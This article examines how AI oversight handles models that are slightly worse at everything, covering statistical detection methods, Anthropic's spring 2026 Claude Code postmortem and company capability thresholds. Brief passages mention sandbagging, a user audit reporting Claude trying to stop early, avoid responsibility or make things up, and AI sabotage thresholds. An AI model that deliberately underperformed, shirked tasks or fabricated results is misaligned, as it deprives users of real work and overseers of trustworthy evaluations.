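# AI oversight and the model that is worse at everything but has no specific fault

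## What a uniformly worse model is and why single tests miss it

AI oversight is the laws, company policies and technical checks that governments and developers use to try to keep AI models safe and dependable. Much of it consists of reactions to particular events, and depends on someone identifying a specific ability, harm or fault. A company tightens its safeguards when a model shows a dangerous ability, a developer notifies the authorities when a model contributes to a defined kind of harm, and engineers fix a bug once someone finds it.

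A *uniformly worse model* performs somewhat below its comparison point on nearly every task, and no single task or component explains the gap. It differs from a model with an *isolable fault*, a single cause, such as a bug or a bad setting, that engineers can find and repair separately from the rest of the model.

Suppose a provider replaces Model A with Model B. The provider has 40 tests, on subjects from tax law to programming, and over the long run Model A gets 80% of the questions right on every test and Model B gets 78%. Hardly anyone would notice the difference in an afternoon's work. But if each model decided 100 million cases at those rates, Model A would make 20 million errors and Model B would make 22 million. The extra two million errors, a 10% increase, would look no different from the errors Model A was already making.

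### What "worse" can mean

In the simplest sense, Model B is *less capable*, meaning it solves fewer problems. Most benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks developers use to compare models, measure this.

A model can also become less reliable in use while solving as many problems as before. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took their idea of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They divided it into consistency from run to run, robustness to faults and rephrased instructions, predictability (whether a model's stated confidence matches its success) and safety (limited damage when something goes wrong). To measure consistency, they run an AI agent several times on the same task and compute (2p − 1)², where p is its success rate. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds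 half the time. An agent that solves four tasks in five every time, and never solves the fifth, scores 1. An agent that solves each task on four attempts out of five has the same 80% accuracy but scores 0.36. Because the second agent can fail at any task, its users have to check everything, whereas users of the first can learn which tasks to keep for themselves.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks. Over 24 months, accuracy rose rapidly but overall reliability improved only slightly, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow base, but the result suggests that a replacement model may lose ability and gain consistency, or the reverse.

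A model may also be *slightly worse behaved* on every safety measure, complying with a few more harmful requests, flattering its users somewhat more, and skipping confirmation steps a little more often. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to measure such changes. Part of the method is to compare two samples of the same model, where any difference must be noise. Small declines can matter more in safety than in capability. If a model keeps to its rules 98% of the time instead of 99%, its violations have doubled. Averages can also hide the worst cases. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason, since an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would have an excellent average.

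A model that deliberately underperforms on tests, a behaviour known as sandbagging, is a different problem, because its real ability is higher than its scores.

### Why nobody finds a fault

A model that seems weaker in no particular way may have a specific fault that engineers have not found yet, so diffuse symptoms are poor evidence of a diffuse cause. In *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon ran Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with some of its internal calculations at lower numerical precision, a common way to save memory and time. Pooled accuracy over a suite of six benchmarks fell by 0.79 percentage points, from about 42.4%. The loss showed mainly on three large benchmarks, while a few tasks showed none and one score rose slightly. The cause was one setting, which an engineer could switch back, but anyone who saw only the scores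 would have thought the model was vaguely weaker.

By contrast, a compressed version of the larger Llama-3.3 70B dropped from 57% to 18%, and the researchers suspected a bug in the software that ran it. People tend to investigate a drop that large, but they can more easily disagree about smaller declines, as they did with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in spring 2026.

In other cases the decline has many small causes. A provider might make twenty changes in a year to save money or speed up responses, each lowering performance by a tenth of a percentage point. Together they turn Model A into Model B. Each change would pass its own check, since no ordinary test can detect a drop of that size. Reversing any one change would recover almost none of the loss.

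The model may simply be weaker. Kübler and colleagues also tested a Llama model that its makers had pruned, by removing some of its internal connections, and then trained to imitate a larger model. It scored 2.6 points below the original. Nothing in it was broken, but a smaller network is less capable, and a provider may reasonably accept that in return for speed or a lower price. There is no fault to repair in such a case, so the remaining options are to use a different model, narrow its use, or warn users.

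An outsider usually can't tell these situations apart while the search for a cause continues. A rule that depends on a diagnosis may not take effect for a long time, and if the model is simply weaker, there will never be a diagnosis.

### What sets a rule off, and what it compares

A *trigger* is the condition that has to hold before a rule requires anyone to do anything. AI rules rely mainly on three.

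A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, usually at something dangerous such as helping to build weapons, at which stricter safeguards are required. Model B is less capable than Model A, so it is further from reaching any such threshold.

A reportable incident is a legally defined event that a company must report to the authorities. The EU AI Act uses the term *serious incident* for an incident or malfunction that leads to one of four listed kinds of harm, and California's law on frontier AI uses *critical safety incident*. Some of Model B's two million extra errors may well cause one of the listed harms, but Model A's errors could too. Only someone who knows the *denominator*, the number of times each model was used, can tell that Model B fails more often.

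A duty can also begin, end or change because of a test result, which makes it an *evaluation-triggered obligation*. Rabanser and colleagues propose something like this for companies, which could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its pilot phase. Bank supervisors already count the errors of banks' risk models. A test result is the trigger most likely to affect Model B, but whether it does depends on the size of the test and on the *baseline*, which is what the rule compares the model's performance with. The table gives five possible baselines, with invented figures for all except Model A.

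| Baseline | Figure | Model B, at 78% |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier version (Model A) | 80% | Worse |
| The provider's stated figure | 75% | Better than promised |
| Similar products | 76% | Slightly better |
| A human doing the same work | 70% | Better |
| A fixed standard | 75% | Passes |

With these figures, Model B is worse than its predecessor but satisfactory by every other measure. The verdicts would change with other figures, so whoever picks the baseline often determines the outcome before anyone runs a test.

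Four questions bring out how any given rule would treat a model like this:

1. What sets the rule off?
2. With what does it compare the model?
3. Does somebody have to find a cause?
4. What can an authority order when there is nothing to repair?

Causes and remedies are easy to overlook because they are straightforward for most products. When a car has bad brakes, a mechanic can replace the faulty part.

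### The assumption that AI works

AI rules may pay so little attention to ordinary performance partly because of how people argue about AI. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and her co-authors, observed that deployed AI systems often do not work, and that scholars, journalists and policymakers take too little notice. People often debate whether a system is ethical or aligned with human values before anyone has asked whether it works and does anyone any good. A law that assumes AI systems work will guard against their misuse but have little to offer a person harmed by one that doesn't work.

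Raji and her co-authors built a taxonomy of failures from a set of case studies. Some systems attempt the impossible, such as reading criminality from a face. Others are badly designed or engineered, break down after deployment when conditions change, or never had the abilities their sellers advertised. The impossible systems resemble a model that is simply weaker, in that no patch will make them work. The paper treats the US Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medical devices, and the draft EU AI Act as partial exceptions to the general neglect of such failures, and it looks to existing law for further tools.

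Later work mostly took up the argument rather than disputing it. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), on the regulation of "impossible AI" in the United States, recommends that AI policy in general focus on whether systems work, because such rules would be more likely to catch impossible systems without naming them. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduced the taxonomy in its section on malfunctions. It added that representative tests of a general-purpose system are hard to design and that some problems may appear only in real use, which fully applies to Model B. Raji returned to the subject in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which finds that the validity of fixed benchmarks is in doubt and that case-by-case testing rarely scales.

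The leading models of late 2026 obviously work for a great many things, so one could argue that the argument is dated. But the evidence is mixed even for these models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

The argument has a more serious limit. A regulator who accepted all of it and demanded proof that every system functions would approve Model B, because a model that gets 78% of questions right functions. The taxonomy has no natural place for a system that works but does so slightly less well than its predecessor.

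### One score from many benchmarks

A uniform decline should be easier to spot on a single scale than across forty separate scores. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one such scale, using a method from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different exams. If some pupils sat both exams, the examiners can work out which was harder and adjust everyone's marks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the same approach for AI models.

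Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The slope sets how quickly the expected score rises as capability increases. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. A computer estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by finding values that would plausibly produce all the known scores.

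The resulting numbers are meaningful only relative to each other. Epoch AI fixed the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On that scale, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Because the method produces a range for each model, it also produces the probability that one model is really better than another. GPT-6 Astra had a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

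By the formula, Model B's fall from 80% to 78% corresponds to about 0.6 index points on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and about 1.5 points on one with WeirdML's. When Epoch changed its statistical method in the autumn of 2026, the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 moved by about one point on average. A decline that adds two million errors to 100 million decisions therefore moves the index roughly as much as that change in method did.

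A fall in the overall score would not prove a uniform decline either, because a collapse on a few benchmarks could lower the score by the same amount. The gap between real models usually varies from one skill to another. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but behind it in software engineering, by 164 to 167. The index also has the weaknesses of the benchmarks it combines, since developers can tune a model to do well on particular ones.

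### Forty tests, one at a time and together

Each of the provider's 40 tests uses a sample of 500 questions, so a model's score depends partly on which questions were chosen. Model A should get about 400 right on one test, but it might get 392 or 409 on another 500 questions of the same kind. The *standard error* is the typical size of this chance variation. For questions with right and wrong answers, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. For Model A that is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points, and for Model B it is 1.9.

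The gap between the two scores includes chance variation from both. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which is 2.6 points. The gap is 2 points, so z, the gap divided by its standard error, is about 0.78.

An analyst looking only for declines conventionally requires a z of at least 1.64, because two equally good models would produce a value that high only one time in twenty. They would produce a z of 0.78 or more about 22% of the time, so Model B's deficit on one test is unremarkable. Model B would come out ahead on eight or nine of the forty tests. A longer test would help, and Miller calculates, on reasonable assumptions, that it would need about 1,000 questions to detect a three-point gap four times out of five. By the same formula, it would need about 2,200 to detect a two-point gap as reliably.

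The obvious next step is to check whether any of the 40 results stands out. But if each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 40 tests of two equally good models will raise at least one false alarm 87% of the time. The usual remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the significance threshold for each test to 0.125%, or a z of about 3.0. Model B's deficit will meet that threshold on any given test only about 1.2% of the time, and on at least one of the 40 tests about 39% of the time. An analyst who follows this standard procedure will therefore report no significant decline on any test about three times out of five.

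A *pooled test* treats the 40 tests as one test of 20,000 questions. The gap remains 2 points, but the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, falling from 2.6 points to 0.4. This makes z about 4.9, a value that two equally good models would reach less than once in a million attempts. The pooled test would miss Model B's decline less than once in a thousand attempts.

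In simulations by Kübler and colleagues, pooling had the most power when a decline was spread across tasks. When only one task had suffered, they got better results from a "max drop" test, which checks whether the single most significant fall is too large to be due to chance. The max drop test therefore suits a search for an isolable fault, but it is the wrong test for Model B.

Both Miller and Kübler and colleagues also recommend giving the two models the same questions and comparing them answer by answer. Suppose the models' results differ on 50 of the 500 questions, a typical share for a compressed model and its original. Model B's net loss of ten then consists of 30 questions that only Model A got right and 20 that only Model B got right. If the models were equally good, Model A would win 30 or more of the 50 about 10% of the time, so one test is still weak evidence that Model B is worse.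 Over 40 tests with the same split, the count is 1,200 to 800, and z rises to 8.9.

Kübler and colleagues used this method to detect a drop of 0.3 points in Llama-3.3 70B. That result is modest evidence, because it was one of 17 comparisons and only just significant. The 0.79-point drop in the smaller Llama is much stronger evidence, with odds of tens of thousands to one against chance. Both models, and Model B, would have passed a rule of thumb they took from earlier work, which treats a loss of up to two points as negligible. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for this kind of comparison, notes that researchers have mostly reported evaluation scores without a margin of error.

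The figure of 4.9 holds only if luck on one test is unrelated to luck on another. But the 40 tests may share source material, a marking program or a way of phrasing instructions. If the phrasing happens to suit Model A, it raises Model A's score on all of them, and averaging will not remove the effect.

Statisticians express this as a correlation, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. With T tests and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the average (the square of its standard error) is 1 + (T − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for independent tests. For 40 tests and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9, which coincidentally equals the original z. The standard error is then √4.9, or about 2.2, times as large, and z falls from 4.9 to 2.2. Two equally good models would produce such a result about once in 75 attempts, and the pooled test would miss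 Model B's decline more than a quarter of the time.

The correlation of 0.1 is only an example, but errors of this size do occur. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the proper standard error was three times the naive one, because models tend to get questions on the same passage right or wrong together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing (2026), who found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Correcting for that would lower a z of 4.9 to between 2.0 and 2.9.

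Adding more tests of the same sort hardly helps. If the tests' errors have a correlation of 0.1, the combined z-score stays below 2.5 however many tests the provider runs. Tests written by other people, with different material and scoring methods, would help more because their errors would have less in common.

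## The decline of Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026 many programmers complained that Claude Code had got worse. According to the trade site LeadDev, they said it followed instructions less reliably, took inappropriate shortcuts and made more mistakes on complex work it used to handle well. Fortune (2026) reported that several had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Nobody outside the company could identify one thing that had broken, so the complaints made the model sound uniformly worse.

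On 23 April, Anthropic published a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces the complaints to three separate changes in the software around the model.

### Three changes in seven weeks

The first change was to *reasoning effort*, the setting for how long the model thinks before it answers. More thinking generally gives better results, but it takes longer and uses more of the customer's allowance. Anthropic had set the default to high when it brought Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February, and some users then found that the model thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. On 4 March the company lowered the default to medium, which in its own tests had given slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. It told users about the change in a dialog box and later added reminders that they could switch back, but most stayed on medium. After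 more complaints, it restored the higher default on 7 April.

The second was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. On 26 March Anthropic released a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, the program kept clearing it at every later turn of that session. Claude had less and less record of its reasons, so it became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tool. The bug also stopped Claude Code from reusing stored text that makes repeated requests cheaper, and Anthropic believes this is why some customers hit their usage limits sooner than expected. Engineers fixed the bug on 10 April.

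The third change was a line added to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's messages. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April, tended to be wordy. The new line limited it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

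The 3% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic did not give the number of tasks or a margin of error, and one low score among many evaluations can easily be due to chance, as with single tests of Model B. Chance is a less likely explanation here, though, because the same drop appeared in two models.

None of the three changes affected the systems that run the model or the API, through which other companies' software sends requests directly to Claude. So by Anthropic's account, the model itself did not change. The model produced worse work because Claude Code gave it less time to think, discarded its reasoning or made it keep its answers short.

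### Why it looked like one broad decline

The changes affected different people at different times. The lower effort setting affected anyone who kept the default, while the bug affected only people who returned to a session after a long break. Both were active from 26 March to 7 April, and none of the three changes was active from 10 to 16 April. One programmer could have had a bad March and a good week in April while a colleague noticed nothing until the prompt changed. Together, such reports made the tool seem vaguely and inconsistently worse.

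Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, but at first it could not distinguish them from the usual variation in user feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use of the tool reproduced the problems. The bug was especially hard to catch because it appeared only in sessions that had sat idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find, and one of them hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The faulty code had already passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause. Afterwards they gave Opus 4.7 the code and the related code it needed for context, and it found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not.

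The bug and the prompt line were faults that could be isolated, even though their symptoms were diffuse. The effort setting is harder to classify as a fault. It was easy to reverse, but Anthropic had chosen it deliberately, judging slightly lower intelligence a reasonable tradeoff for speed. If customers had accepted medium effort, Claude Code would have stayed slightly less intelligent by default, with nothing to repair. Anthropic insisted in its postmortem that it never intentionally degrades its models, which is compatible with this decision only because the company changed the product and not the model.

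### What one user's records showed

The most detailed outside evidence was an audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions between 30 January and 1 April. LeadDev attributed it to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at AMD. When posting the text in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) explained that Claude wrote the audit from that user's own logs.

The audit covered 234,760 tool uses by Claude. Up to 12 February, Claude read 6.6 files for every edit, and after 8 March it read 2.0. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. The user interrupted it 0.9 times per 1,000 tool uses in the good period and 5.9 times in the bad one. These measures are useful because they don't depend on anyone's impression of quality, and a programmer can collect them without Anthropic's help.

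They also have serious weaknesses. All the logs come from one person, who in early March went from running one to three sessions at a time to running more than five, spread over ten projects. Someone supervising that many sessions might well interrupt them more often even if the model had not changed. Reading per edit also varied widely within the period the audit calls good, falling from 21.8 in the first recorded week to 6.3 in the second, a bigger drop than any later one. A script that caught Claude trying to stop early or avoid responsibility fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the user wrote it in response to those incidents, so the earlier zero is weak evidence that the behaviour was new.

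The audit attributed the decline to Claude thinking less, and linked it to an update that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, replied that the update affected only the display and that an analysis of saved transcripts might mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. His reply doesn't fully answer the audit's argument, because each block of reasoning carries a coded signature, and in 7,146 cases where the text was still visible, the length of the signature closely tracked the length of the reasoning. From the signatures, the audit estimated that the typical block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 by the end of the month and 600 after 12 March.

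If that estimate is right, about nine-tenths of the fall came before the first change listed in Anthropic's postmortem. Cherny offered adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to think, as a possible explanation for this earlier fall. Claude Code began using it on 9 February, when Opus 4.6 launched. The audit's baseline for reasoning ends on 8 February, so the audit may partly compare two models. Cherny also read five transcripts from another user, whose sessions had all been set to high effort. He reported that Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it made things up, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning and said the team was investigating. The postmortem does not list this among the causes, so its explanation may be incomplete.

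### The faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic had a similar problem the summer before. *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs in the systems that run Claude, which did affect the API. On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server, so some people were affected much more than others.

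A second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The third, in the compiler that translates code for the chips, sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. It appeared and disappeared with unrelated conditions, such as whether engineers had debugging tools on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

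Both episodes had three separate causes, early complaints looked like normal variation, and Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem. In 2025 this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that checks only the final answer may not register it. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous quality checks on the systems its customers were using. Seven months later its evaluations again failed to reproduce what users were reporting. This time the trouble was in Claude Code rather than in the systems that serve the model, and tests designed around one kind of fault may be of little use in detecting another.

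### A complaint without a cause

Someone eventually found a cause in both Claude episodes, but similar complaints about Google's Gemini have no identified cause. *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026) reports on a poll that the news site Android Authority published on 3 November. More than 1,200 readers voted on whether Gemini had got worse in recent months. Over 60% said it had, just under 20% said it hadn't, and 14.6% weren't sure. Among Gemini users, nearly two in three thought it had declined.

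The voters chose themselves, so the poll does not have the margin of error of about three points either way that a random sample of users would have. People with a grievance are more likely to vote in a poll about it, and those who had seen other complaints online may also have looked for faults. The question suggested a decline, and judging by the reported percentages, there was no separate answer for people who thought Gemini had improved. The poll also covered both the models and the assistant built on them, in whatever product each reader used.

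The result is good evidence that many of the site's readers are unhappy, but weak evidence that Gemini has changed. One commenter guessed that Google had set it to use less computing power. That might be the cause, but so might a bug, a weaker model or rising expectations, and Walker's article does not show which it was. Complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026 were no easier to interpret.

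### Testing a model from outside

Users can do better than a poll, most obviously by running the same benchmark every day. Early in 2026, qwesr123 reported in a Hacker News comment, in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, that a tracker run by MarginLab showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% over a month in Claude Code's accuracy on a set of programming tasks. A forum comment is a weak source, but the method is sensible because it tests the product people use. However, detecting a four-point drop this way takes weeks, because with 50 tasks a day, one day's score has a standard error of about seven points. Another project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because of the cost.

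*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) adds that budgets and rate limits usually prevent auditors from repeating a benchmark often enough to detect that a cheaper, lower-precision copy has replaced a model. Most later methods therefore check only whether the answers come from the same model, not whether they are right.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat each answer as one draw from all the answers a model might give to a prompt. If nothing has changed, today's answers should resemble last month's as closely as last month's resemble each other. Their test scores the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token (a word or piece of a word), and then calculates:

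distance = average similarity among old answers + average similarity among new answers − 2 × average similarity between old and new

To test whether a distance is too large to be due to chance, a computer can repeatedly shuffle the old and new answers together, split them at random, and count how often the split gives a distance at least as large. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test typically detected a reduction in precision or a hidden watermark 77.4% of the time, at a false alarm rate of 5%. It detected the mildest reduction in precision much less often. It nearly always detected the replacement of one model with another, but the rate fell to about three times in four for closely related models in Meta's Llama family.

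Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each a company's version of a Llama model, in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released model, and no test cost more than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Anyone can download Llama and use it as the reference. For a closed model such as Claude, the only reference is its own earlier answers, which someone must have collected before the decline began.

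Newer methods are far cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a model the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. Some providers also return the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the method compares averages over several requests.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need token probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints in the earlier study returned. It uses *border inputs*, prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. At the lowest randomness setting, the model sometimes picks one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, after which it always picks the same token. An unchanged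 model that chooses evenly between two tokens would still pick the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time, but the chance of this happening on all of five border inputs is about one in a thousand.

The table compares the methods on deliberately altered open models. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0.9 means the method rates a randomly chosen altered model as more suspicious than an unaltered one 90% of the time.

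| Method | Size of one test | Score | Hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra benchmark | 100 questions, 10 answers each | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25 prompts, 10 answers each | 0.67 | $146 |
| Token probabilities | 1 prompt, 10 answers | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | 5 prompts, 3 answers each | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The last row comes from a later experiment with more models, so it is only roughly comparable to the other rows. Many of the alterations were extremely small, which partly explains the low score for model equality testing.

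In real use, the probability method flagged 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints in just over four months. The border-input method flagged eight across 53 endpoints in 23 days. A public changelog directly confirmed one of the eight, in which Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. For most of the others, nobody outside the providers knows what changed, if anything.

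Passing such a test proves little if a provider wants to cheat. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could recognise specially constructed queries and send them to the genuine model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used model equality testing on three unofficial resellers of well-known models and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" differed from the official version. It cautions that a pass applies only to the sampled prompts and does not certify that the service is honest.

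The tests also don't measure quality. On a set of programming problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between the distance between two versions and the gap in their accuracy. To learn whether a changed model is worse, a user needs to compare the two versions' right and wrong answers question by question, as Kübler and colleagues recommend. They suggest dropping questions on which the versions are unlikely to disagree, since these add work but no information. They cut one large benchmark almost in half this way while keeping most of the useful questions.

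Probably none of this would have explained the Claude declines. In early August 2025, when the routing error affected 0.8% of requests, a test with 250 answers would have included about two misrouted ones. The API did not change in spring 2026, so a test of it should have found no difference. An outsider would have had to test Claude Code itself. To catch the bug, they would also have had to leave a session idle for an hour and then continue working in it, which only someone who already suspected the cause would think to do.

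### Who looked for the causes

Neither of Anthropic's postmortems mentions notifying a public authority or any intervention by one. An authority may still have been involved, but on the published record, customers complained and Anthropic investigated itself. During the 2025 faults, it posted updates for customers on its public status page under the title *Model output quality* (2025). In 2026, it reset all subscribers' usage limits as compensation, regardless of any remedies they may have had under consumer law. It also promised to run more tests on every change to the system prompt and to introduce riskier changes gradually.

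Anthropic said that users' specific, reproducible examples made the fixes possible. But only the company had the code, the records of past changes and the power to reverse them. It also decided when to publish and how much to explain. A software executive quoted by LeadDev noted that the postmortem came about seven weeks after the first change. Fortune reported that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response. InfoQ (2026) reported complaints that Anthropic had changed the system prompt without telling anyone, and that the postmortem did not address Claude Code passing tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model.

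Even so, Anthropic was more forthcoming than some other companies. In the summer of 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked several providers about suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details.

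## Company safety frameworks and their capability thresholds

Anthropic investigated Claude Code because customers complained. Its main safety policy did not require the investigation, because that policy deals with catastrophes. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published similar documents, and all three companies rely mainly on capability thresholds.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and the company's policy page (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023. The policy is voluntary and covers only "catastrophic risk", by which Anthropic means the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. The company deals with legal duties, including those under California's law on frontier developers, in separate documents.

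### How a capability threshold works

Anthropic starts by describing dangerous abilities in words. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known kinds and one for novel kinds. The third concerns AI that could automate research, especially research on AI itself. The fourth concerns AI that an organisation relies on heavily and that could sabotage that organisation in a way that makes a later global catastrophe more likely.

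The company then gathers evidence about whether a model has the ability. For known weapons, a model reaches the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Staff test what the model knows and can do in biology and chemistry, and judge whether it could give that much help.

If they think it could, Anthropic applies stronger safeguards, called ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers (separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content), checks on users who want an exemption, payments to people who find ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the model. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had these protections. Claude Sonnet 4, which was noticeably weaker in biology and chemistry, had lighter ones. So a large enough loss of ability can lead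 the company to relax a model's safeguards.

Deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold depends mostly on judgement. Until October 2024 Anthropic used tests it had specified in advance, but it found that they could miss new risks and that its best tests changed too often. It now argues each case on all the evidence, but this too has become harder. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that in August 2026 Anthropic said it was less confident than before in its assessment of an internal model called Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability.

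In one of the tests that still had room to show improvement, a model has to find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved. Anthropic thinks a model that scored about 85% could replace its research staff. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the company's August report, gives scores of 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2. Mythos 5, the later public model, did worse than Mythos Preview even though Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, which should have lowered Mythos Preview's score. This is only one test, and the gap could be due to chance. Even if the decline is real, it makes no difference to the threshold, because both scores are well below 85%.

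### The condition that a model be "more capable"

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a separate, full risk analysis when it releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. Anthropic does not write a full analysis for every release, and the policy does not put a number on "significantly".

The baseline is therefore the strongest model analysed so far, which may be far ahead of a new model's direct predecessor. A company that had analysed one large model could then release a series of small, cheap ones, each better or worse than the last, without having to do a separate analysis for any of them. Model B is weaker than Model A, so its release does not require one.

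For models that Anthropic uses only internally, the condition depends on risk instead of ability. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has analysed, either by automating research or through *misalignment*, which roughly means behaviour that departs from what its developers intend. A model that was less capable but much worse behaved could meet this condition, but not the one for public releases.

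| Duty under version 3.4 | What prompts it | Does it apply to Model B? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate analysis of a public model | Significantly more capable than every model already analysed | No |
| Separate analysis of an internal model | Significantly greater risks than those already analysed | Only if it behaves much worse |
| Risk Report | Three to six months since the last one | Yes, along with all other public models |
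| Compulsory outside review of a Risk Report | The report covers a model that can automate AI research, and the public version omits important information | No |

Earlier versions of the policy had a similar condition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. From October 2024, that meant either a fourfold increase in *effective compute* or six months of accumulated improvements made after a model's initial training. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods, so doubling both quadruples it.

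The six-month limit applied whether or not a model had improved, so it could have led to an assessment of a model that had become worse. But the assessment would have looked for dangerous abilities, and a weaker model would have passed more easily.

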